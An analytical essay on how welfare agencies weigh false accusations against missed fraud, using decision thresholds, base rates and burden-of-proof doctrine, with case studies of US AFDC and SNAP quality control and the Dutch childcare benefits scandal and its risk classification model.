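# Missed fraud, false accusations and the failures of automated welfare enforcement

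## Two kinds of error, their costs and the burden of proof

Welfare agencies check whether the people they pay are eligible, and these checks can go wrong in two ways. An agency can wrongly treat someone as owing money or having committed fraud, which is a false accusation (a false positive), or it can fail to catch a real fraud or overpayment, which is a missed fraud (a false negative). Between 2005 and 2020, agencies using automated enforcement made false accusations on a very large scale in the Dutch childcare benefits system, Michigan's unemployment insurance and Australia's Robodebt scheme. One explanation is that the people who built and ran these systems treated a missed fraud as much worse than a false accusation. Testing this explanation requires a way to express how much worse they considered it, and a way to infer that from a system whose designers never wrote it down.

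An overpayment is money paid above entitlement for any reason, including the agency's own mistake; fraud also requires intent. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the British ministry that pays benefits to about 24.3 million people, sorts overpayments by cause every year. DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) defines fraud as a case in which a claimant, with evident or suspected fraudulent intent, gave wrong or incomplete information or failed to report a change, and could reasonably be expected to understand the effect on the benefit. Without evidence or suspicion of intent, the same lapse is claimant error. Official error is a mistake or delay by officials to which nobody outside the department materially contributed. DWP spent £308.6 billion in the financial year ending 2026. It estimates that overpayments due to fraud were 2.2% of that sum, those due to claimant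 error 0.6% and those due to official error 0.4%, and that underpayments were equal to 0.4%.

Nearly a third of the overpaid money was not fraud, even when suspected fraud is counted. An agency that calls every overpayment fraud will falsely accuse people even when it calculates the overpayments correctly.

### The action threshold

Suppose an official has a file and an estimate, p, of the probability that the person committed fraud. If the official accuses, the accusation is false with probability 1 − p, and the expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP, where c_FP is the cost of one false accusation. If the official lets the case go, the expected cost is p × c_FN, where c_FN is the cost of one missed fraud. The two are equal at

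p* = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

When the probability of fraud exceeds the action threshold, p*, accusing has the lower expected cost. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) derive this form of the standard decision-theory rule in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*. They add that if the cost of either error is missing, there is no threshold and no action is justified. An agency that acts anyway has in effect assumed a value for the missing cost.

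The threshold p* depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If the loss ratio R is c_FN / c_FP, then p* = 1 / (1 + R). An agency that considers a missed fraud ten times as bad as a false accusation (R = 10) should act once the probability of fraud reaches 1/11, or 9.1%, which means acting against people who are very probably innocent. An agency that considers a false accusation ten times as bad (R = 1/10) should wait until the probability reaches 90.9%. If the costs are equal, the threshold is 50%.

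The formula does not determine what the costs should be. The cost of a missed fraud includes the money lost, the unfairness to others who pay and claim honestly, and any encouragement to others to commit fraud. The cost of a false accusation includes the money wrongly demanded, the rent the person could not pay, the months spent on an appeal and the stigma. Most of the harm from a false accusation falls on the claimant and never appears in an agency's accounts, which is one reason to expect agencies to set its cost too low.

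### How rare fraud makes a good test unreliable

The probability p depends on how common fraud is as well as on how good the test is. Suppose 2% of 100,000 recipients commit fraud, and a test catches 90% of the fraudsters and wrongly flags 5% of the honest recipients. It flags 1,800 of the 2,000 fraudsters and 4,900 of the 98,000 honest recipients. The test's precision, the share of flagged people who are fraudsters, is therefore 1,800 out of 6,700, or 27%.

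If the agency accuses everyone the test flags, it makes 4,900 false accusations to catch 1,800 frauds. That is worth doing only if a missed fraud is at least 4,900/1,800, or about 2.7, times as bad as a false accusation. If a false accusation is instead ten times as bad as a missed fraud, the policy does about 27 times as much harm as it prevents. To be worth using under that weighting, the test would have to flag no more than about 180 honest people, roughly one in 540 instead of one in 20.

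The 2% is an invented share of people, and the 2.2% that DWP reports is a share of money, so the second does not confirm the first. DWP also publishes shares of claims, which vary widely between benefits. It found that 2 in 100 State Pension claims were overpaid, for any reason, compared with 21 in 100 claims for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes. A test for overpayment with the same 90% and 5% rates would have a precision of 27% on the pension and about 83% on Universal Credit. If an agency pilots such a tool where overpayments are common and then runs it where they are rare, most of the people it flags will owe nothing.

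The example also omits the option of investigating a flagged case further before deciding, which takes staff time and worries the claimant. If p is 27% and the two errors are weighted equally, accusing has an expected loss of 0.73 of a false accusation, and letting the case go has an expected loss of 0.27. A check that settled the matter would therefore be worth making if the staff time and worry together counted for less than 0.27 of a false accusation. A precision of 27% may be quite good for choosing which files to investigate, but it is very poor for deciding which debts to collect.

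### The burden of proof

Lawyers considered this problem long before anyone wrote the formula. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that "it is better that ten guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer." As a statement about costs, this means that one false conviction is worse than ten wrongful acquittals, so R is below 1/10 and the threshold is above 90.9%. Matthew Hale had put the number at five a century earlier, John Fortescue had put it at twenty before that, and Benjamin Franklin later put it at a hundred. Those ratios would put the thresholds at about 83%, 95% and 99% respectively. The ratio can also be read as a count of errors, which, unlike the relative cost, depends on who comes before the court. In the example above, the test misses 200 fraudsters and flags 4,900 honest people, so about 24 innocent people come under suspicion for each guilty one who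 escapes.

The most thorough criticism of this way of thinking is *Burden of Proof*, by the economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow (2012). *Burden of Proof* argues that the burden of proof divides errors between wrongful liability and wrongful exoneration, and that the right division depends on consequences left out of slogans such as "better that ten guilty men go free than that one innocent man suffer". Kaplow compares this to medicine, where whether it is better to leave ten sick patients untreated than to operate on one healthy patient depends on how deadly the disease is and how dangerous the surgery is. High stakes alone don't settle the question, because they make both errors worse, and if both harms grow by the same factor, the balance between them stays the same.

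For decisions about future conduct, such as granting a licence or approving a drug, Kaplow's test has three parts: how many harmful and benign cases there are, how likely the evidence is in each, and how much is gained or lost by stopping each. This is the action threshold in other words. In the worked example the populations stand at 2 to 98 and a flag is 18 times as likely for a fraudster as for an honest person (90% against 5%). Multiplying gives odds of 36 to 98, which is the 27% again, and the costs then settle whether 27% is enough. The ordinary civil standard, under which a claim succeeds if it is more likely true than not, keeps the first two parts and drops the costs. (Even the usual reading of that standard as a probability above one half has critics: Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, argues that it should be a ratio of probabilities.)

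The threshold of proof is harder to set for penalties for past conduct, and here Kaplow departs from the simple formula. His analysis depends on how people act when they expect to be judged. A lower threshold deters some wrongdoing but also chills some innocent conduct that looks like it. Suppose a lower threshold raises the expected penalty from 100 to 110 for wrongdoing and from 10 to 12 for innocent conduct. The only additional people it deters are wrongdoers who stood to gain between 100 and 110 and innocent people who stood to gain between 10 and 12. The size of each group is an empirical question. In welfare, the innocent conduct is claiming a benefit one is entitled to, and the people chilled are those who go without it for fear of a debt letter years later. Kaplow also shows that a higher standard of proof could, in plausible conditions, increase the number of false findings, for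 instance because weaker deterrence leads to more wrongdoing, which prompts more investigations that catch innocent people.

Stopping next month's payment is mostly a decision about the future, and the formula fits it fairly well. Demanding repayment with a penalty for what happened three years ago is mostly a sanction, and there the formula works only if the two costs somehow include deterrence and chilling effects. Kaplow concedes that the evidence needed to set thresholds his way is not readily available. He also sets aside distribution, a large omission in a field where the wrongly accused are usually poor.

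Kaplow's article also deliberately leaves out how an official should decide when evidence is missing, which may be its most important omission for welfare enforcement. An official can apply a threshold only to the evidence available, so a burden of proof also needs a rule for who loses when a person does not reply or nobody can find the record. Kaplow notes that legal writers have given this rule more attention than the threshold itself. A rule that decides against the silent person is an adverse default. Blackstone was wary of such rules. His sentence about ten guilty persons comes from a passage on presumptions, and he goes on to endorse Hale's rule against convicting a man of theft merely because he will not explain how he came by some goods, unless someone proves that a theft took place.

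Failure to reply is some evidence of fraud, but often weak evidence. Suppose the agency writes to the 6,700 flagged people, and 60% of the fraudsters and 30% of the honest people don't reply. That leaves 1,080 fraudsters and 1,470 honest people who haven't replied, and the probability of fraud among them has risen from 27% to 42%. A rule that decides against everyone who doesn't reply would falsely accuse all 1,470 honest people without anyone having weighed the evidence.

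Adverse defaults can also enter the statistics. DWP's *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026) explains how the department estimates fraud from a random sample of claims. If a claimant does not supply the requested evidence and DWP ends the claim, it assumes fraud, then checks for new evidence after four months. DWP also records fraud when people stop engaging after the first contact, and it suspends their payments before ending their claims. The note states that the results are "not a measure of proven fraud". When DWP began removing the assumed fraud for Universal Credit claimants who came back and passed the checks, its fraud figure for the previous year fell by £130 million. This was only about 2% of the benefit's overpayments that year, but the correction covers only the people who returned. An agency that takes its base rate from these statistics is therefore using a figure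 that counts some non-response as fraud.

### Where an operator sets the weighting

Few agencies write down a loss ratio, meaning the weight they give a false accusation relative to a missed fraud. But they set one implicitly through at least five choices: the score cut-off, when to decide against a claimant by default, the size of the sanction, whether payment stops before or after review, and which errors they count.

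The cut-off is the most visible sign of how an agency weighs the two errors. Many systems give each person or claim a risk score, which ranks them by estimated chance of error or fraud, and staff act on those above some line. The decision should be judged by the people just above the line, because the average chance of fraud in the whole flagged group is higher than theirs. If people at the line have a 10% chance of having committed fraud, accusing them makes sense only if missing a fraud is at least nine times as bad as making a false accusation (a loss ratio of 9), even if a lower ratio would justify accusing the group as a whole. An agency may have drawn the line there simply because its staff could handle that many letters, but the effect on the person who gets the letter is the same.

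Under an adverse default, where the agency rules against anyone who doesn't respond, the balance between missed fraud and false accusations depends heavily on details that look clerical, such as how many days people have to answer, where the agency sends the letter, and how far back the payslips it requests go. Each of these changes the share of honest people who don't respond, and so how many of them the agency rules against.

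A heavier penalty raises the cost of a false accusation, so an agency should require stronger evidence before imposing it. If both errors cost £1,000, the threshold for finding fraud is a 50% probability. If a penalty raises the cost of a false accusation to £4,000 and the cost of a missed fraud stays the same, the threshold should rise to 80%. An agency that raises its penalties but accepts the same evidence is therefore giving false accusations less weight relative to missed fraud. Kaplow would object that heavier sanctions also deter fraud, so the right threshold need not rise as much. That is a fair point about people who choose to cheat, but it has little force for those who filled in a form wrongly or did nothing wrong.

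If the agency stops payment before reviewing a case, the claimant bears the financial risk until the review ends, whereas continuing payment leaves that risk with the agency. Suppose everyone flagged in the example receives £800 a month and a review takes three months. Stopping payment first would withhold about £11.8 million from honest people to keep £4.3 million from fraudsters. Honest claimants would eventually get their money back, but many of them cannot wait three months for rent money. The agency also has a reason to stop payment first, because money is hard to recover once paid. DWP recovered about £1.2 billion in a year in which it overpaid £9.9 billion.

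The last of the five is bookkeeping. Until recently, DWP's fraud and error statistics included money that claimants missed out on because they had reported their own circumstances wrongly. Since the financial year ending 2024 it has published this separately, and DWP's *Unfulfilled eligibility in the benefit system* (2026) puts it at £3.7 billion, or 1.2% of spending, three times the underpayment rate that remains in the main series. DWP's reason is that people are not legally eligible for an increase until they report the facts correctly. But this means the main series counts a claimant's honest mistake as an error only when it costs the department money. Members of Parliament have complained of a similar imbalance in DWP's published work on root causes. According to Civil Service World's *DWP urged to target staff mistakes in fraud-and-error crackdown*, they found that this work focused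 on claimants' errors and fraud, although officials' own errors had led to £1.0 billion of overpayments and £1.2 billion of underpayments in 2024–25. DWP also draws its sample from claims in payment, which leaves out people whose claims it has already wrongly ended.

### Revealed weighting

Choices like these imply a revealed weighting, which is the loss ratio that would make an operator's actual design rational, whether or not anyone wrote it down. An agency that accuses all 6,700 people in the example acts as if a missed fraud were at least 2.7 times as bad as a false accusation.

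The words "as if" matter because an agency's choices depend on its beliefs as well as its values. Suppose the same agency believed that its test flagged one honest person in a thousand instead of one in twenty. It would then expect 98 false accusations against 1,800 correct ones, and could run exactly the same system while believing that a false accusation is eighteen times as bad as a missed fraud. Its values would satisfy Blackstone, but it would be wrong about how often the test flags honest people. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) face the same problem in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, where they infer loss ratios from language models' medical decisions. The same choice fits different losses under different beliefs, so they also ask each model for its probabilities. With a government agency, one has to look for evidence of its beliefs in pilot results,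 audits, internal warnings and appeal statistics, and find out who had read them. The system may also not reflect any one person's judgment, since a statute can fix the penalty, a contractor the cut-off and a manager the deadline for replies without anyone choosing the combination.

However, ignorance is only a partial defence. An agency could quickly discover a precision of 27% by checking a few hundred flagged cases by hand, and measuring missed fraud every year but never false accusations suggests that it cares more about missed fraud. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) treat a strong asymmetry in a system's errors as a sign that its operators may not be serving the public. They sensibly propose that such an asymmetry should trigger a rebuttable presumption in favour of further disclosure. The operator would then have to explain the pattern,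 and may have a good explanation.

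## How United States welfare programmes came to penalise overpayments more than wrongful refusals

American welfare offices weighed the two kinds of error unequally long before they used algorithms. During the 1970s the courts gave claimants some protection against losing benefits by mistake, while the federal government began to measure how much each state overpaid and threatened to charge the state for it. The errors that harmed claimants were mostly wrongful refusals, in which an office denies or stops aid to someone entitled to it. A wrongful refusal need not involve an accusation, but the family still loses the money, and the action threshold is calculated in the same way as for a false accusation.

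### Hearings before and after the cut-off

In the late 1960s, a New York City caseworker who thought a family no longer qualified for welfare could have its aid stopped within days. The family got a letter giving the reasons and had seven days to ask a higher official, in writing, for a review. If that official agreed with the caseworker, payment stopped at once, and a proper hearing came later. Families sued, some of them on Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), the main cash benefit for poor families, which the states ran with federal money. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court held that they had a constitutional due process right to a hearing before their aid stopped. They could speak in person, question witnesses against them and bring a lawyer, and an impartial official had to give reasons for the decision.

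The majority openly weighed the two errors. Stopping aid by mistake could deprive a family of "the very means by which to live" while the dispute went on, and people looking for food money are badly placed to fight a bureaucracy. Continuing aid meant paying some ineligible people who would probably never have the money to repay it, a loss the majority accepted. Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, objected that the state would have to go on paying even deliberate cheats money it had never owed them. The ruling moved the financial risk of a disputed case from the claimant to the agency, but only for people already receiving aid.

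In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a disabled worker asked the U.S. Supreme Court for the right to a hearing before his disability insurance was stopped, and lost. Officials had stopped his benefits after deciding from a questionnaire and medical reports that he had recovered. The majority set out three factors for deciding how much procedure a person is due: the private interest at stake, the risk of error and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and the government's interest, including cost. It reasoned that disability insurance does not depend on financial need and that doctors can give their evidence in writing. It also warned that, because welfare budgets are limited, the cost of protecting the undeserving might come "out of the pockets of the deserving". The worker already had a continuing burden of proving his disability, and a hearing decision took more than a year. Justice William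 Brennan noted in dissent that the family had lost its home and furniture and was sleeping in one bed.

The opinion gives no formula, but its factors imply that a safeguard is worth having if its cost per case is less than the loss to a person wrongly cut off, multiplied by the share of cut-offs it would correct. Suppose a prior hearing costs $300, including benefits paid in the meantime, and catches every mistake. If 12.2% of cut-offs are mistaken, the hearing is worthwhile when a mistake costs the claimant at least about $2,500, compared with about $9,100 if 3.3% are mistaken.

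The parties in *Mathews* could not agree on the error rate, and the case provides three figures. Claimants won 58.6% of appeals that went beyond the first reconsideration. Reversals at every stage amounted to 12.2% of all denials, or 3.3% without those made at the first reconsideration, which usually took about two months. In the two lower figures, every unappealed decision counts as correct. However, some reversals rested on new evidence, so not every reversal showed that the original decision was unreasonable.

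The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw was especially concerned about mistakes that nobody appealed. In *How Much of What Quality?*, he noted that federal district courts reversed or sent back nearly half of the disability denials appealed to them, while the agency's own appeal judges heard relatively few cases. According to Daw, Pache and Zhou (2026) in *Due Process on Hold*, his wider criticism was that burdensome appeals reveal only a small fraction of an agency's errors. If 1,000 of 10,000 cut-offs are wrong and one wronged person in ten appeals, appeals can correct at most 100 errors, and the agency may believe its error rate is 1% when it is 10%. Mashaw therefore wanted agencies to monitor accuracy across all their decisions instead of waiting for complaints.

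### What quality control counted

AFDC already had monitoring of this kind. *Issues and Alternatives for Reforming Quality Control Systems* (1986), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes the system in place since 1973. Each month a state drew one sample from the families it was paying and another from those it had refused or cut off. Reviewers contacted the families being paid and their sources of income, checked the families' assets and recorded any mistakes. Federal staff repeated between a sixth and a third of the completed reviews, and a formula combined the state and federal findings.

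The payment error rate was the share of benefits overpaid to eligible families or paid to ineligible ones. Congress set the limit at 3% from the financial year 1984. Above that, the federal government could withhold its share of the wrong payments, which was more than half. Reviewers also counted underpayments and wrongful refusals, but these did not affect the penalty.

The penalties were meant to recover federal money that states had misspent, and a wrongful refusal spends none. This focus makes sense for a funder protecting its budget, but it falls short of the programme's basic objective, which GAO describes as paying the correct amount to everyone eligible. For food stamps, which helped poor households buy food, a 1980 law made states liable for underpayments as well as overpayments, but a 1982 law removed their liability for underpayments.

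Until 1983 AFDC also offered most states bonuses for good performance. Eighteen states earned a total of $2.7 million over two and a half years, whereas the government levied about $69 million in AFDC penalties for 1981 alone. When GAO considered new bonuses that would take wrongful refusals into account, it listed as a possible disadvantage that fewer such refusals would mean larger caseloads and higher costs.

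Overpayments were a real problem. AFDC and food stamps together still lost almost $2 billion a year to wrong payments in the mid-1980s, even after AFDC's error rate had fallen from 16.5% in 1973 to 6.5% in 1983. It is unclear how much of that fall came from better administration. GAO attributes part of it to simpler rules and changed definitions of error. Simon's *Legality, Bureaucracy, and Class in the Welfare System* (1983) cites a study that attributed half of the fall between 1975 and 1977 to reviewers having more cases and less time to find mistakes in each.

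### Proof by paperwork

William Simon, a law professor, had represented welfare recipients in Boston from 1979 to 1981. He credited much of his understanding of quality control to conversations with Evelyn Brodkin and Michael Lipsky, who published a critical study of it in 1983. His evidence comes mostly from one state and partly from his own clients, but it shows in detail how the incentives reached caseworkers.

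Under the older approach, caseworkers were supposed to presume that a claimant was telling the truth and to make their own enquiries if they had doubts. As late as 1969, the federal government proposed that states should rely on applicants' statements unless something looked incomplete or inconsistent. By the time Simon was practising, claimants had to prove almost everything with documents. Massachusetts listed thirty documents it might request, and a typical applicant needed about half of them, from five or six bureaucracies. One mother lost her grant because the school office was closed in August and she could not get a letter confirming a child's enrolment. She had produced letters from all four of her children's schools three times in the previous six months.

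Simon argues that quality control reinforced this change, which had already begun. Checking that a file contains the right document is easier than finding out whether a family is eligible, and it leaves reviewers less room to disagree. Reviewers faulted offices for mishandling bank accounts that relatives had opened in a child's name, but apparently didn't explain how to decide which accounts counted. Some caseworkers then counted all of them, because quality control gave them a reason to resolve doubts against the claimant. Strict paperwork requirements could also help claimants. For a few months in 1980, Boston caseworkers believed they could not cut a grant over a reported pay rise until they had three weeks of pay stubs.

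AFDC reviewers counted a payment as a "technical" error if the file lacked evidence of a Social Security number or of registration with a work programme, even when the family's income justified the payment. GAO calculates that leaving out such errors would have lowered the national error rate for 1981 from 7.6% to 6.5% and the number of states facing penalties from 28 to 19. It also defends counting them, because both requirements were legal conditions of eligibility and officials needed Social Security numbers to check for undeclared income. But federal data for part of 1982 attributed 95.6% of the Social Security number errors to the states, not the families.

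In 1979 Massachusetts learned that its payment error rate was 14.9% and that it might lose nearly $5 million. Missing Social Security and work-programme papers accounted for 41% of the rate. According to Simon, the welfare department pulled every recipient's file and threatened to end aid to those whose papers were missing, without asking the agencies concerned whether recipients had registered. This adverse default made families bear the risk of the state's own poor filing.

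Caseworkers could also apply a bad formula without a computer, making a mistake similar to one Australia later automated. Simon describes an instruction to average a claimant's three most recent weekly pay stubs and multiply by 4.3 to get a monthly income. For someone who worked three weeks a month at $100 a week, this gave $430 instead of $300, so the grant was too small. One caseworker knew the result contradicted the regulation but felt bound by the handbook.

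### How refusing doubtful claims lowers the error rate

Suppose a state pays $100 million a year to 25,000 families, $4,000 each, and the federal government covers 55% of it. The state is unsure whether 2,500 of the families are eligible, and 1,000 of them are not. It pays them all, so $4 million goes to ineligible families in this group, and it pays another $2 million wrongly elsewhere. Its payment error rate is 6%, twice AFDC's 3% limit, and it stands to lose the federal share of the excess $3 million, or $1.65 million.

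If the state refuses all 2,500 doubtful families, it pays out $90 million, including $2 million in error. Its error rate falls to 2.2%, and it avoids the penalty. The state has also refused 1,500 eligible families a total of $6 million, but those refusals count only in the separate measure that carries no penalty. It could also report the full $10 million it withheld as error prevented, much as New York later published a figure for the fraud it had prevented.

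Investigating the doubtful families would also lower the error rate. If the investigations were accurate, the state would pay out $96 million, $2 million of it wrongly, for a rate of 2.1%. But it would have to pay for the investigations, plus $2.7 million as its 45% share of the $6 million owed to the eligible families. Refusing all the doubtful families would protect the state from the penalty almost as much, and would cost it less.

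The rule also implies a revealed weighting. For a state above the limit, each extra dollar of benefits raises the amount of error it may make without penalty by three cents. If the only possible mistake is paying an ineligible family, approving a claim increases the expected penalty whenever the chance of ineligibility exceeds 3%. A state that cared only about the penalty would refuse every claim above that line, as if one payment to an ineligible family were about 32 times as bad as one wrongful refusal. Real states had other reasons to pay people, including appeals, politics and the consciences of their staff. The penalties were also partly a threat: Simon reported in 1983 that the government had not yet imposed any under the recent laws, and in 1986 GAO still doubted how much it would recover. (Michigan's unemployment agency would later have a more direct financial stake, through a fund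 that received the penalties it collected.)

### Food assistance and the 2025 budget law

AFDC no longer exists, but food stamps continue as the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which served about 41.7 million people a month in the financial year 2024. In the 1980s the food stamp programme checked refusals in a separate sample, as AFDC did, but gave them slightly more weight than AFDC. A state with few payment errors could get extra federal money for administration if its rate of wrongful refusals and cut-offs was also below the previous year's national average. GAO counted 17 states that earned $10.5 million this way over a year and a half. A state with a high rate of wrongful refusals could lose the bonus but faced no penalty for them.

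Federal reviewers still sample SNAP cases and now look for underpayments as well as overpayments. But Daw and colleagues point out that these reviews focus on payment errors, not on eligible households that never manage to complete an application. Losing a family's application therefore doesn't count as a payment error, even though underpaying the family by $50 does.

Missouri shows how many people such a measure can miss. Applicants there had to complete an interview, usually by ringing a call centre, and some said they had rung ten or twenty times without getting through. Callers abandoned 32% of the calls that reached the interview queue. Daw and colleagues report that nearly half of the state's denials were for not completing the interview, whether or not the applicant was eligible. A federal judge ruled in *Holmes v. Knodell* that this violated due process. Daw and colleagues know of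 no earlier ruling that an operational system such as a call centre had violated due process. Their paper doesn't establish how many of those refused were eligible. A reviewer who checked only whether the interview had taken place would find nothing wrong with these denials.

The federal budget law of 2025 gave states a stronger reason to watch their payment error rates by requiring those with high rates to pay part of the cost of SNAP benefits. The federal government had previously paid for the benefits in full, so a state saved almost nothing by refusing a household. A state that has to share the cost can save money by refusing doubtful households, because it pays fewer benefits and its error rate may fall. Hiring more people to answer the phones and check those households' claims could also lower the rate, but the state would have to pay part of their wages. GAO had said in 1986 that one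 possible drawback of tougher food stamp penalties was that states liable for benefit costs might reconsider running the programme at all.

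## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, 2005 to 2026

The Dutch childcare benefit, introduced in 2005, put the financial risk of an overpayment directly on parents. American quality control had put it on the states, which passed some of it on to claimants through refusals and demands for paperwork. The Dutch tax authorities, who ran the benefit, demanded tens of thousands of euros from families over small mistakes and falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. The scandal brought down the cabinet in 2021. The size of the debts came from a reading of the law, not from the algorithm the tax authorities used to choose whom to check, but the scandal has since become a standard example of harm done by an algorithm.

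### Paid in advance, settled afterwards

Dutch parents who work or study can claim part of the cost of registered childcare from the state. *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International's study of the scandal, gives the share as 33.3% for families with high incomes and up to 96% for those with low incomes. The tax authorities pay the benefit in advance and work out the exact entitlement later, when the parent may have to repay some of the money. A parent whose pay rises during the year can therefore be overpaid without having lied.

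Paying first spares poor families a long wait for money they need now, but any family may have to pay money back after the final calculation. Dutch benefits still work this way. The finance ministry told parliament in its *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2025) that monthly payments are always an advance on an entitlement that is not yet final. The letter covers benefits for rent, healthcare and children, which together came to about €22 billion in 2025 and went to more than six million households.

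### A missing €200 and a debt of €11,520

Parents had to pay the part of the childcare bill that the benefit did not cover. Until 2019, the tax authorities and the highest administrative court interpreted the law to mean that parents who could not prove they had paid this share in full had no right to any of the benefit. According to Amnesty International, the authorities could reclaim everything they had paid and stop all future payments if a parent's contribution was late or incomplete, or if a signature was missing from the childcare contract.

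Suppose a low-income family and a high-income family each have childcare costs of €12,000 a year and each leave €200 of their own share unpaid. The benefit covers 96% of the low-income family's costs and 33.3% of the high-income family's.

| | Low-income family | High-income family |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit received | €11,520 | €3,996 |
| Family's own share | €480 | €8,004 |
| Repayment if officials reduce the benefit in proportion | €192 | €67 |
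| Repayment under the all-or-nothing rule | €11,520 | €3,996 |

Under the all-or-nothing rule, both families repay sixty times what a proportionate rule would require. The low-income family owes nearly three times as much as the other for the same missing €200 because it qualified for more help. If it makes the same mistake three years in a row, it owes €34,560.

These debts may not have been false positives in the usual sense. The family had left €200 unpaid and, under the law as officials read it, owed €11,520. An auditor checking the decision against the rule would have found no error. Even a perfectly accurate detection system would have led to ruinous debts if officials applied this rule to the people it identified.

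The all-or-nothing rule also ignored the difference between fraud and an honest mistake. If the low-income family had invented its childcare, reclaiming only €192 would leave the state €11,328 short. If it had merely missed a bill, reclaiming the full sum would take €11,328 too much from the family. An official who considered these two errors equally bad would demand the full sum only when fraud was more likely than not. The rule let officials demand it without making that judgment.

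### Suspicion of whole groups

Amnesty International dates the tougher approach to childcare benefit fraud to 2011. In 2013, television journalists reported that gangs were bringing Bulgarians to the Netherlands to register at an address, claim housing and healthcare benefits, and leave. The fraud was real, and pressure from parliament for action grew. That year the national ombudsman, who handles complaints against the government, said there was less benefit fraud than ministers claimed, citing a fraud rate of only 0.0001% of spending on the basic pension. But a pension is much easier to administer than a benefit that depends on income and hours of childcare, so this figure is little evidence of how common childcare fraud was.

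The tax authorities set up a team to pursue "facilitators", meaning businesses suspected of helping people commit fraud. If parents used a childcare agency under suspicion, the team investigated them as a group. In 2017 the ombudsman criticised the authorities for treating 232 families in one such case with disproportionate harshness.

Officials also selected groups by nationality. Amnesty International, drawing on an investigation by the Dutch Data Protection Authority, describes a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals that led officials to investigate all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. If everyone in the alert was guilty and nobody else was, between 2.0% and 2.5% of the applicants had committed fraud. That might justify a quick look at each file, but accusing the whole group would make sense only if a missed fraud were at least 39 times as bad as a false accusation.

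A group investigation can look much more reasonable to officials who believe that most of the group is guilty. Suppose officials stop payments to all 232 families of a suspect agency because they believe 80% of them are at fault. They expect to harm about 46 innocent families, and they could defend the decision even if they considered harming an innocent family up to four times as bad as missing a guilty one. If only 2.5% are actually at fault, they harm 226 innocent families. Because they stop everyone's payments before checking any files, they learn which figure was closer only after the harm is done.

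The tax authorities also had a financial reason to accuse people. They had to show that the money they seized from alleged fraudsters covered the cost of detecting fraud. Amnesty International calls this a perverse incentive, because money taken from innocent families also counted. The all-or-nothing rule made the target much easier to meet. If checking a family cost €1,000, recovering €192 would lose money, whereas recovering €11,520 would cover that check and ten more. The target is some of the best evidence of how the operation weighted errors, since every euro recovered counted towards it and apparently nothing was deducted for money recovered wrongly.

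### Stopped payments and missing papers

When the risk model selected a parent, the authorities suspended payment immediately and investigated afterwards. The low-income family in the example would lose €960 a month while its childcare provider went on charging €1,000. The parents would have to find the money or take the child out of childcare, which might mean giving up work. If they fell behind on the fees, the authorities would have a new reason to withdraw the benefit, because the parents had not paid their contribution.

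Officials then asked parents for more evidence that they were entitled to the money. Parents who asked what was wrong or missing often got no answer, and Amnesty International reports that the authorities consistently refused to explain their decisions. This adverse default was especially harsh because parents could lose everything over a document without knowing which one it was, whereas families in Massachusetts in 1979 at least knew which papers the welfare office wanted.

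Even an honest and organised family could easily fail such a check. In an invented example, a year's file contains 20 items, such as invoices, proofs of payment and signatures, and an honest family has a 98% chance of getting each one right. The chance of getting all 20 right is 0.98^20, or about 67%, so about a third of honest families will have at least one fault. If 2% of families commit fraud and all of them have faulty files, fewer than 6% of the faulty files belong to fraudsters. An agency that reclaimed the full benefit in every faulty case would be acting as if letting off a fraudster were at least 16 times as bad as reclaiming the full benefit from an honest family. Any rule that makes one fault in a long file decisive will catch many honest people.

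### The "intent or gross negligence" label

Parents who owed the tax authorities money could normally ask to repay it in instalments, but the authorities refused anyone they had labelled as acting with deliberate intent or gross negligence. According to Amnesty International, parents already marked as fraudsters were given this label by default if they had received more than €10,000 in benefit in a year or had to repay more than €3,000 in total. Nobody checked whether they had acted intentionally. The authorities used the €3,000 threshold to process thousands of requests for instalment plans more quickly.

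The size of a debt is poor evidence of intent. A family with several children in childcare for 32 hours a week could easily receive more than €10,000 a year in benefits. If officials reclaimed a full year's benefit from a family on the 96% rate, the debt would exceed €3,000 as long as the childcare had cost more than €3,125. Both families in the example would owe more than €3,000 because of their missing €200. The all-or-nothing rule therefore produced large debts, which officials then treated as proof of bad intent.

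The label made false accusations much more harmful without requiring any further evidence. A debt of €11,520 spread over two years is €480 a month, already a lot for a low-income family, but a parent with the label had to pay it all at once. Some families lost their homes because they could no longer pay the rent or mortgage, and others went through unemployment, illness or divorce. The authorities also took some affected parents' children into care. The government was still reporting to parliament on help for these young people in September 2026, in a letter republished as 1848.nl's *Voortgang Uithuisplaatsingen Kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire (UHP KOT)* (2026).

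### The risk classification model

The tax authorities introduced their algorithm, the "risk classification model", in 2013 to check new applications and renewals. Its developers compared past applications that officials had classed as correct with ones they had classed as incorrect. The model used several dozen risk factors, and each one that applied to an application added one or more points to its risk score, depending on the factor's weight. Applications scored higher the more they resembled those that officials had classed as incorrect. The model was also partly self-learning, so it could adjust its scoring without a programmer writing each change.

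The system approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to a civil servant for manual review. The reviewer got no explanation for the high score. Amnesty International reports that reviewers could still mark a parent as a fraudster for any mistake, however minor. A reviewer who does not know why an application is suspicious can do little except ask for more documents and look for any fault, and under the all-or-nothing rule, a parent might lose the whole benefit over a single one.

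One of the risk factors was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and people without it received higher scores. The government told Amnesty International that considering citizenship did not mean using nationality as a risk factor. This is unconvincing, since two people with otherwise identical applications would get different scores if only one of them was Dutch. The cabinet itself admitted in 2021 that parents with a foreign or second nationality were more likely to be investigated. (Rotterdam, Amsterdam and the Dutch student grant agency also had trouble with the ways they selected people for checks.)

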